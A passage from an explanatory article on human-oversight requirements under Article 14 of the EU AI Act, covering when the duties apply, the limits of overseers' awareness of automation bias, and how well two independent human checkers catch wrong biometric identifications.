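- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

These duties don't apply yet. Under *Article 113*, as amended in 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives August 2028 as the end of the main stages.

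Article 14 doesn't mention difficulty. A provider could describe a system's limitations by saying that it is 97% accurate, but an overseer can't use that figure to decide which answers to check. They would need to know which kinds of case the system gets wrong, including any that look easy to people.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, because people who know about the bias can still fail to notice when it affects a decision. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they had thought about the AI's wrong suggestions. The 91 who answered gave similar ratings for easy and hard biographies, although participants accepted the wrong suggestions far more often on hard ones.

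*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats awareness of automation bias and a proper understanding of the system as parts of effective oversight. Planting errors in the output would directly test whether overseers catch mistakes, though Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require such a test.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If each person catches 60% of wrong identifications and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. In one of the image tests, the error consistency between two people was 0.33. If the misses correlate at that level, the two checkers together catch about 76%.
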